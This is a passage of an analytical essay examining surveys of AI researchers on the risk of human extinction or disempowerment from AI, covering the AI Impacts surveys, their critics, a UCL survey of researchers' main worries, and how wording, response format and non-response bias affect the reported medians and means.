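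This criticism applies to the outcome question but not to the direct ones, which don't tell respondents to assume that such machines will exist. Someone who thinks they are impossible can answer 0 to question 1. Anyone who reports the outcome question has to include that assumption. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance that it would turn out extremely badly if it did. The researcher correctly answers 10 percent, although the overall chance is 5 percent. On the general perspective, AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

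Dietterich also doubts that most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis", and notes that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. This is the more serious objection, because the survey takes about 15 minutes, so few people can have spent more than a minute or two on extinction. In a headline, their guess looks the same as an engineer's estimate of the chance that a dam will fail, which might rest on decades of records. Dietterich would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit carefully. That might lead to better arguments but not to agreement, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk and hardly changed their estimates.

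Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be able to do, or when. He thinks such vague ideas distract people from duller problems that are already urgent.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who checked the 2022 claim), objected to the choice of experts. AI Impacts had added four publication venues for 2023 but left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. She had received an invitation and ignored it, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects that people who do reply are more junior or more eager to be heard.

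Adding the two conferences would probably have changed the results only a little. If it had brought in another 100 answers to question 1, all of them 0, the mean would have fallen from 16.2 to 15.1 percent and the share of answers at 10 percent or more from 47 to 44 percent. The median would probably have stayed at 5 percent. Mitchell's point about who replies is harder to settle with a calculation, though AI Impacts has measured some differences between people who answered and people who didn't.

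Another objection, from the philosopher Émile Torres, is that polls of AI experts have a poor record of predicting developments in the field. Recent evidence partly supports this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The forecasts covered AI capabilities, so they don't test anyone's estimate of extinction risk. But they give no reason to think that experts exaggerate how much AI will change, and a poor record is a reason to distrust low answers as well as high ones.

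Scientific American also reported suspicions about AI Impacts' funding. Some of it has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. AI Impacts adds that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little incentive to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias.

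None of these objections shows that the true risk is lower than the researchers said. If respondents were guessing, their answers could be too high or too low. The magazine's headline says that the survey exaggerates the risks, but its subheading says only that the survey "may have been biased" towards alarm.

### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London tried an alternative in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They argue that surveys like that of AI Impacts treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They think asking for a probability of extinction reveals little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for people who see the risks differently.

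It is fair to say that a headline reporting only "5 percent" hides the diversity of views, but less fair to say so of the survey, whose answers to question 1 ranged from 0 to 100 percent. But respondents who were asked only about extinction could not say that something else mattered more to them, whereas the London team let respondents say so.

The team started from 43,325 papers on AI posted to a public archive between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors, including social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences. The team emailed 99,516 of them at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only. The people whose answers the team analysed came from at least 92 countries, most often the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and 77 percent worked in universities or research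 organisations.

The response rate depends on whom one counts:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote an answer about their main worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6 percent. AI Impacts gives it as 4 percent and compares it with 15 percent for its own 2023 survey. But the 15 percent includes everyone who answered at least one question, so the closest comparison is with 7.6 percent. Counting only people who reached the end, the rate was 14 percent for the AI Impacts survey and 5.3 percent for the other. The AI Impacts survey had a considerably higher response rate on either count, but the gap is smaller than the one AI Impacts reports.

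AI Impacts also criticises the London team for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys and for not making clear how it chose whom to invite. The 2026 paper answers much of this by describing the sampling in detail and explaining that the analysis kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form. It also acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

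The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and people answered in their own words. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and coded all the answers by hand, with up to three categories for each. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
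| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 125 people therefore named existential risk, which put it 16th on the list. The abstract rounds their share and says that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks", despite the attention these risks get from the media and policymakers.

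### What the 3 percent can support

The figure depends partly on how the team divided up the answers. The AI Impacts questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and question 2 is about losing control of AI. The London team counted extinction, "disempowerment" and "alignment and control" separately. The three categories add up to 8.4 percent, but one answer could fall into several of them, so the share of people who named at least one is between 4.0 and 8.4 percent. The upper figure would nearly match misinformation, but merging other categories would raise their totals too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, far more people named harms from how humans might use AI than extinction, disempowerment or loss of control.

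The survey results don't show that researchers are unconcerned about extinction. Team members drew that conclusion in an article for the research programme Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. By the same reasoning, researchers would also be unconcerned about bias, privacy and the environment, since fewer than one in twenty named each of these.

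The team's own data contradict that reasoning by showing that many people can share a worry that few of them put first. When respondents could tick several harms on a list, the use of data without consent was among the three they chose most often. Yet only 4.0 percent had written about privacy as their main worry, and 1.1 percent about training data. Similarly, a large majority agreed that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, but only 3.8 percent named inequality.

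The ten invented researchers show how few people may name extinction as their top worry even when the median probability they give it is 5 percent. Their probabilities of extinction or similar were 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent. Suppose all ten also see a 60 percent chance that criminals will use AI to do serious damage, and each names the more probable danger as their top worry. Only the researcher who said 70 percent would name extinction, and the other nine would name crime.

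If the ten researchers weighed each danger by how much harm it would do, most would presumably name extinction, since even a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is worse than a near-certain rise in fraud. The two surveys are consistent, but their results are hard to explain together. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents to question 1 gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If many of the archive's authors would have answered similarly, most of those who would have named something else as their main worry. Perhaps people worry about dangers that are near, or that they can do something about. Or perhaps they type 10 percent without quite believing it, as Dietterich would suspect. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, which would be the obvious way to find out how those who answer 10 percent describe their worries.

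The two teams agree more than their headlines suggest. AI Impacts admits that its respondents may have had disasters other than extinction in mind, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. Both surveys also found researchers fairly hopeful. In the London survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. On the 2023 survey's question about outcomes, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined mean probability of 52 percent and the two bad ones 27 percent.

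An accurate headline for the London result would be "Few AI researchers name extinction as their top worry". It would correct the impression some readers have that researchers think about little else. O'Donovan and colleagues found that even among respondents who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, only 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not consider it inevitable.

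### AI Impacts' defence of guesses

AI Impacts doesn't claim that its respondents are good forecasters. It points out that their answers differ so widely that most must be far wrong, although the group's combined estimate could still be good. Its main defence of the survey is that the results refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true.

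This is a good argument for having published the results, but it is weaker now than in 2022 because worry within the field has become well known. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to understand or control it.

The other defence is that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to regulate a technology or speed it up depends on someone's view of its benefits and harms, even if that view is unwritten. AI Impacts argues that, without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. A minister who rejects a safety measure because extinction sounds like science fiction has in effect assumed a probability close to 0, which nobody can examine.

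A critic could accept all of this and still want the numbers kept out of headlines. A minister can read a paper with its caveats, but many newspaper readers will see only the headline. AI Impacts itself comes close to what Dietterich wants when it says that people should treat the answers as rough estimates, and that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures.

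Editors who drop the survey's numbers may still quote other probabilities, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent or a chief executive's latest estimate. The London team complains that a few powerful people dominate the debate, and a survey of more than a thousand researchers is one of the few available checks on them. Grace argued only, in Scientific American, that there should be at least one survey on existential risk, without excluding research on everything else.

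### Asking what should be done

Surveys can also avoid probabilities by asking researchers what they want to happen. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems).

A headline can instead report whether most researchers favour a slowdown in AI development, which readers are unlikely to mistake for a forecast. Researchers' answers also reflect considerations that a probability leaves out, such as how bad a disaster would be and the downsides of delay. But readers can't tell which considerations led to an answer. One researcher might want a slowdown to prevent extinction and another to protect jobs, so majority support doesn't show that most researchers fear extinction. And someone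 who sees a 20 percent risk of extinction might still oppose a slowdown because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

"Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies. A total of 55 percent could mean that 50 percent want to slow down and 5 percent want to stop, or the reverse. A reporter should give the two shares separately wherever possible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September 2026 poll of the American public, separated the two policies in its headline: Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it".

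The November result can't be compared directly with the London survey either. In 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", and someone happy with the present pace could reject both that and a slowdown. Any difference between the two results could come entirely from the change of question.

Answers to policy questions are as sensitive to wording as probability estimates are. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* presented likely American voters with eight versions of the case for federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

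Researchers also have less authority here, because they plausibly know more than other people about what AI can do, but not about how much danger a society should accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, compared the two judgments directly in a survey of national security professionals. A majority thought that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. That majority would include someone who sees a 2 percent risk and tolerates 1 percent, but not someone who sees 10 percent and tolerates 20. Its members therefore find the risk too high or only just acceptable, but they may disagree about its size.

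Petitions are easily confused with such surveys. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many insiders share a concern, but not what fraction of their colleagues do, because people who disagreed had no way to say so. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the option exists, but they do not ask for a slowdown itself.

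A survey could link policies to specific dangers more closely than "slow or stop" does. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedy is most promising for each. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though perhaps also some unexpected agreement between the two countries. If so, anyone reporting the results would again have to describe a range of opinions.

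## How much the answers depend on the wording of the question

The choice between median and mean may not matter much if researchers' answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a rough comparison using the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the choice of summary matters slightly more than the wording. For question 1, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent, about three times as high. Across the survey's four wordings, the mean ranges from 9 to 19.4 percent, a factor of just over two, and the median ranges from 5 to 10 percent. Wording had a much larger effect in an experiment on members of the public, where changing it moved the median by a factor of 750,000.

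### The same median, different means

In 2023, the outcome question and question 1 both had a median of 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent for the outcome question and 16.2 percent for question 1. Nearly everyone who answered question 1 had answered the outcome question earlier in the same survey, so the gap between the means can't come from surveying different people.

Read literally, the outcome question should have drawn the higher answers. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and many routes from AI to extinction depend on it. "Extremely bad" is also a broader category than extinction or similar. Suppose a researcher gave the average answer to each question and thought such machines 80 percent likely. The 9 percent risk from the outcome question would contribute 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 points to the answer to question 1. The other 9 points would have to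 come from the 20 percent chance of a future without such machines. The researcher would then have to put the risk in that future at 45 percent and, oddly, consider weaker AI five times as dangerous.

Respondents could give the higher answer to question 1 without contradicting themselves if they expected kind and competent machines to run everything forever, and counted that as permanent disempowerment but not as extremely bad. Probably few people reasoned like this in a 15-minute survey.

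The format seems a more likely cause. Someone who feels that AI could easily end in disaster can type 50 on question 1 without considering anything else. On the outcome question, the same answer leaves only 50 points for the other four outcomes, and the respondent can express some of the pessimism by giving points to "on balance bad" instead. People who see little risk have less reason to adjust their answers, because 2 or 5 percent fits easily into the total. This would lower the high answers and leave the median unchanged, which matches the results. Only about one respondent in ten gave the worst outcome 25 percent or more, while about one in four seem to have answered 20 percent or more on question 1.

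The 2022 results complicate this explanation. AI Impacts used the same two wordings that year, and the means were 14 and 15.7 percent, less than 2 points apart. If the fixed total of 100 fully explained the gap in 2023, the gap in 2022 should have been about as wide. Chance may account for part of the difference between the two years, since only 149 people answered question 1 in 2022. Earlier questions in the survey may also have affected the answers. Grace and colleagues added questions about various risks in 2023, and half of the respondents rated dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. The software chose that half at random, so anyone with the public data could check whether those respondents gave lower answers to the outcome question.

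Mixing the two wordings can create a false trend. *Polls and surveys*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a pause in AI development, gives researchers' average answer as 14 percent for 2022 and "between 14 and 19.4%" for 2023. The 2022 figure is the mean for the outcome question, while the 2023 range covers only the direct questions. The mean for the outcome question fell from 14 to 9 percent between the two years, and the means for questions 1 and 2 hardly moved, but a reader of the page would conclude that researchers' fears had held steady or grown.

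### Adding a deadline

Question 3 is question 1 with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median is still 5 percent and the mean is 14.4 instead of 16.2. If the answers to the two questions vary about equally, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more was 41 percent instead of 47, a drop of about two and a half standard errors. The deadline therefore probably lowered some answers.

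Going by the mean answers, almost nine tenths of the total risk from AI falls within the next 100 years. Researchers may believe this, since they gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence will be feasible by 2047, and the danger might be greatest while such machines are new. But some respondents may have paid little attention to the 100-year limit. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, respondents gave even odds of this by 2116. Anyone who expects the danger to come from machines that capable should place a substantial part of it more than 100 years away.

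The date for machines that can do every task is 2047, and the date for machines that can do every occupation is 2116. This gap is a much larger wording effect than any among the extinction questions. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, treats the gap as a sign that the experts "aren't thinking carefully". Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had also just considered four particular jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher.

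Even when the definition of high-level machine intelligence was the same, the dates depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while for those given fixed years and asked for the probabilities, the figure was 34 years. Grace and colleagues conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes have such large effects, even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. The answers on extinction are fairly steady by comparison.

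### What "or similar" covers

Headline writers usually shorten "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" to "extinction". Researchers do it too. For example, Grace and colleagues title the relevant part of their paper "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's main limitations. She chose the longer phrase to include any future that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive. As a result, she writes, it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that this share is low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

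A researcher who answered 5 percent might have meant 4 percent for extinction and 1 percent for disempowerment, or the reverse, or might have thought extinction impossible. So the median for literal extinction could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent. The claim that "researchers see a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone" uses the top of that range.

Grace adds that the short version could mislead people about causes. "Extinction" may suggest an engineered virus or a war fought with autonomous weapons. Disempowerment could happen without any deaths, if companies and governments handed decisions to AI one after another until nobody could take them back. A minister who reads only the word "extinction" might pay for vaccines and shelters, which would do nothing to prevent disempowerment.

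Respondents also have to decide which futures the phrase covers. If a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently, nearly everyone would be powerless, but a human would still be in charge. Respondents might disagree about whether that counts as disempowerment of the species. Because answers to the outcome question were close to answers to the direct ones, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined involved extinction or something similar. The medians were close, but a mean of 9 percent is not very close to one of 16.2 percent. Even if the suggestion is right, it doesn't help to separate extinction from disempowerment.

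Before the survey, AI Impacts had test respondents say aloud what they took each question to mean. That is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but it can't show how much of a single probability is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. A survey would have to ask about the two separately. Until one does, an editor can write that AI might "wipe out or permanently disempower humanity", which is only three words longer than "wipe out humanity". The distinction between extinction and disempowerment also matters when comparing surveys, because the extinction question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not cover disempowerment.

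### One in 15 million

AI Impacts calls the finding of a median of at least 5 percent "robust across question variants". The finding does hold across the variants, partly because so many people enter exactly 5. But all four of the survey's wordings ask for percentages, so comparing them can't show whether asking for a percentage affects the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different format on members of the public, and described the results in its 2023 report on the tournament. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. (The first figure matches the AI researchers' median only by coincidence, since it covers nuclear war, pandemics and everything else.)

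In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute showed participants ten examples of probabilities. They included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The medians were drastically lower:

| Risk by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples | Ratio |
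| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the second format, at least half of the participants thought human extinction this century was less likely than a random baby growing up to be president.

The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* thought that a list of very rare events would make tiny answers seem normal. Another thought that the format would be enough, because people see "1 in X" used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. They suggested testing the two explanations separately by having one group answer in percent after seeing rare events, and another answer in "1 in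 X" after seeing common events, such as rolling a particular number on a die.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", which gives the second commenter some support. Someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering as "1 in X". But this finding is about how people read probabilities, not how they produce them, and it doesn't suggest an effect anywhere near a factor of 750,000.

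A preference for whole numbers may also have contributed. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100, so anyone who wants to give a lower nonzero answer has to type a decimal. With "1 in X", respondents can express arbitrarily small probabilities using whole numbers.

The ratio in the table compares two medians, so it doesn't show that a typical person who first said 5 percent later said 1 in 15 million. The median could have fallen that far even if nearly everyone in the more worried half gave about the same probability both times, as long as everyone in the less worried half dropped to 1 in 15 million or below. That extreme case is unlikely, but only the individual answers would show how many people changed from a substantial risk to a negligible one.

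### Whether the researchers' 5 percent is an artefact

AI researchers also typed percentages, without being shown examples of rare events. If the format inflated their answers as much as it inflated the public's, their median of 5 percent would correspond to about 1 in 15 million, a risk few governments would act on. Even if it inflated them only a hundredfold, the median would correspond to 1 in 2,000.

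An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect was so large that it could be a hundred times weaker among experts than among the public and still cut the experts' estimates by a factor of several thousand.

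Grace responds to this criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that a person whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see how they would get to 5. This is plausible, but the graduates' answers are evidence against it. Their median was also 5 percent, and unless the less worried half accounts for the whole drop, some of the more worried half also gave a far lower probability when the format changed.

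Grace's next argument is stronger. Many researchers gave answers well above 5 percent, and it is hard to believe that someone who typed 50 meant a tiny fraction of 1 percent. If only those who answered around 5 percent had mistakenly given a number far higher than they meant, the true distribution would have many people above 10 percent, many near zero and hardly anyone in between, which Grace thinks would be strange.

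It would be less strange if researchers fell into two camps, and that split would affect the usual summaries very unevenly. Suppose that everyone who answered 5 percent or less on question 1 really meant practically nothing. The median would fall from 5 percent to almost 0. The mean would still be at least 13.5 percent, because those low answers contribute so little to it, and the share of respondents at 10 percent or more would still be 47 percent. The median is robust to a few extremely high answers, but it is the most sensitive of the three to this error.

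Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it is common, someone would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable. The percentage format could have made people answer too high, but the list of examples could just as easily have made them answer too low. Many of the graduates may also have had no settled opinion about extinction, in which case neither number describes a belief they held.

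Finally, she argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who have thought longest about AI risk should give lower answers, since they have had the most chances to see such examples. Respondents who said they had thought a lot about the risk gave similar or somewhat higher answers. But this is weak evidence, because people who already believe the danger is large have more reason to keep thinking about it.

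Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect training in quantitative work to reduce it. AI Impacts could easily test for the effect because it already assigns different versions of the direct question at random. It could give one group a "1 in X" format with examples of rare events, and another group the same examples with a percentage scale. If both groups gave a median near 5 percent, the objection would be much weaker.

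### A forecast that became a probability

Wording can also change between the questionnaire and the report. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" AI progress scenario, and a 28 percent chance that it would most closely match a "slow" one.

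The institute had instead described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate whom everybody expects to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain to win.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent, but the most likely share is 10 percent. The panellist could answer 26 or 10, depending on how they understood the task, or 20 if they misread it as a question about probability.

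Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mismatch within two weeks. By early December the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Even the corrected text may not describe every answer, because at least one participant admitted answering as if the question were about probability.

The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. It can count the panel's choices in 2030, and so score the forecasts and reward accuracy, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. The question was also only one of 18. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings and that the criticism does not change the results much. His argument seems fair.

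The first version of the report used "23%" for something else as well. Murphy and colleagues found that 23 percent of experts expected AI to score at least 90 percent on a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath by 2030. That figure is a count of experts who hold a certain view, while the other is the average of their guesses about a future count. (It is an average because each person's three percentages add up to 100, and the institute wanted the combined figures to do the same.)

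One of the critics suggested asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for their prediction of the panel's vote. The institute had asked for both kinds of answer in the 2022 tournament.

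## Who answered, and whether the extreme answers carry information

A minority of respondents with high answers pulls the mean above the median. On question 1 in 2023, the highest quarter of answers seems to account for more than half of the 16.2 percent mean. If those respondents had good reasons for their numbers, reporting only the median leaves out much of what the survey found. If they answered carelessly, or if worried people were much more likely to take part, the mean is too high.

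### Errors near zero

Suppose everyone in a group believes the risk is 0.1 percent, but one person in twenty types 50 to mean "no idea". The mean is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 50 = 2.6 percent, 26 times what anybody believes. The median is still 0.1 percent.

Mistakes in the other direction can't offset this, because an answer of 0.1 percent can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. If half of the group typed 0 by mistake, the mean would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

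*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research showing that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, underestimate the chance of very likely ones, and avoid answers close to 0 or 100 percent. Averaging their answers doesn't always remove this bias. The argument against the mean therefore assumes that the risk is low. If the true probability of extinction were 90 percent, careless answers would mostly be too low, and so would the mean. Anyone who dismisses the high answers as errors because the risk is obviously tiny is assuming an answer to the question the survey was meant to inform.

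### Fifty-fifty

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, studied surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and got a suspicious "blip" of answers at 50. They found that the blip comes from letting people write any number, and that it vanishes when people choose from a scale with explicit options. They concluded that some people write 50 for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied what makes the blip larger or smaller.

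The direct questions in the AI Impacts survey have the format that produces the blip at 50, and a researcher could well have no idea about extinction. But the published figures limit how much these answers could have raised the mean. On question 1 the 75th percentile seems to have been 20 percent and the 95th was 70, so at most a fifth of respondents typed exactly 50. If a full fifth did, and all of them really thought the risk was 0, the mean should have been 6.2 percent. The median should have been lower too, because a fifth of the answers would move from above it to below it. A milder guess is that a tenth typed 50 and half of those had no idea. Replacing the uninformed answers with 5 percent would then lower the mean by about 2 points, to 14.

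The outcome question gives a rough check on whether "fifty-fifty" answers mean "no idea". It asked respondents to divide 100 points among five outcomes, and someone with no idea wouldn't naturally put 50 on the worst one. Its mean was 7 points lower than the mean for question 1. "Fifty-fifty" answers may explain some of that gap, as may having to divide 100 points.

*What can we learn from the fifties?* points out that treating every answer of 50% as a real estimate biases any average, while removing them all discards the ones people meant. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, look instead at how to redistribute the excess 50s. It would be simpler for future surveys to offer a box marked "no idea".

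This kind of error can distort the median too if enough people make it. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the 2023 results, guessed that many researchers typed 5 to mean "small chance, don't know", and treats the published median as an upper limit on what the middle researcher thinks. In the example of the group that believes 0.1 percent, the median stays accurate only because the people who typed 50 are a small minority.

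### People who did not reply

AI Impacts got answers from 17 percent of the people it contacted in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. Another commenter on Grace's post argued that unconcerned researchers may have ignored the invitation, and noted that leading medical journals want response rates above 60 percent. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, but an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The rate was therefore ordinary for a survey of this size, but the sample could still be biased.

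The size of the bias depends on how strongly people's opinions affect whether they reply. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more are *r* times as likely to reply as the rest. If a share *s* of the recorded answers is at 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited is

*s* / (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

For question 1, *s* is 0.47. The table shows what different values of *r* would imply. The means are approximate. They assume that respondents who answered 10 percent or more averaged 32 percent and that the others averaged 2 percent, which fits the published figures.

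| How likely worried people are to reply, compared with others | True share at 10% or more | True mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two thirds as likely | 57% | 19% |
| Equally likely | 47% | 16% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 37% | 13% |
| Twice as likely | 31% | 11% |
| Three times as likely | 23% | 9% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the commenter that a factor of three, or even two, was implausibly large given that the invitation was about progress in AI. He said the biggest differences between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5 and expected something similar here, so a reported share of 40 percent might really be 30 or 50 percent.

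A bias large enough to seriously distort the mean would also distort the median. On the outcome question, a bias factor of 1.5 would leave the median at 5 percent, but a factor of two would bring it below 5 percent.

Several features of the survey should keep the factor small. The invitation didn't mention risk, though it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about it. People who opened the survey could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and the third page mentions extinction. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it and 492 of them left without answering anything. If all 492 had thought the risk negligible, including them would lower the median on the outcome question to just below 5 percent. AI Impacts thinks many of them left before reaching the third page.

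Payment helps reduce non-response bias by attracting people who don't care about the subject. In a 2023 pilot, Grace and colleagues got a substantially higher response rate from a group offered $50 than from a group offered nothing, so they offered $50 to everyone. A commenter suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100, but Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". AI Impacts still lists much larger payments as a way to measure the bias. If a group offered $500 replied at twice the usual rate and gave the same answers, it would be hard to believe that non-response matters much.

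Some people refuse to answer because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, and only 12 replied. Two wanted to prevent outcomes they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention for present-day problems. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that about a tenth of non-respondents might have similar motives, though it doubts the share is that high. If a tenth did, and all of them would have answered 0 to question 1, the true mean would be 14.8 percent, the share answering 10 percent or more would be 43 percent, and the median would probably still be 5 percent.

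Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry workers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

Correcting these imbalances would change little. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. Even if their mean on question 1 were half that of men, weighting them correctly would lower the overall mean by only about 0.3 points. Researchers who had studied in Asia had a higher median than others on the direct questions, so more replies from Asia would probably raise the results. Industry and academic researchers had the same median. Among all respondents,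 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 percent. The share was 59 percent among those with at least 1,000 citations and 48 percent among those with 20 or more years in their field.

Anyone can look up a non-respondent's age, employer and citation count, but not their views on extinction. Respondents and non-respondents could match on all three and still differ in those views.

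### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

The best evidence against a strong bias comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts defined "a little" for them as "It has come up in conversation a few times". Few of these people can have taken a 15-minute survey because they feared extinction, yet their median answer to the direct questions was also 5 percent.

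This is a good defence of the median but not of the mean. If people who had thought little about the topic hardly ever answered 50 or 70 percent, enthusiasts could still account for most of the gap between the median of 5 percent and the mean of 16.2 percent.

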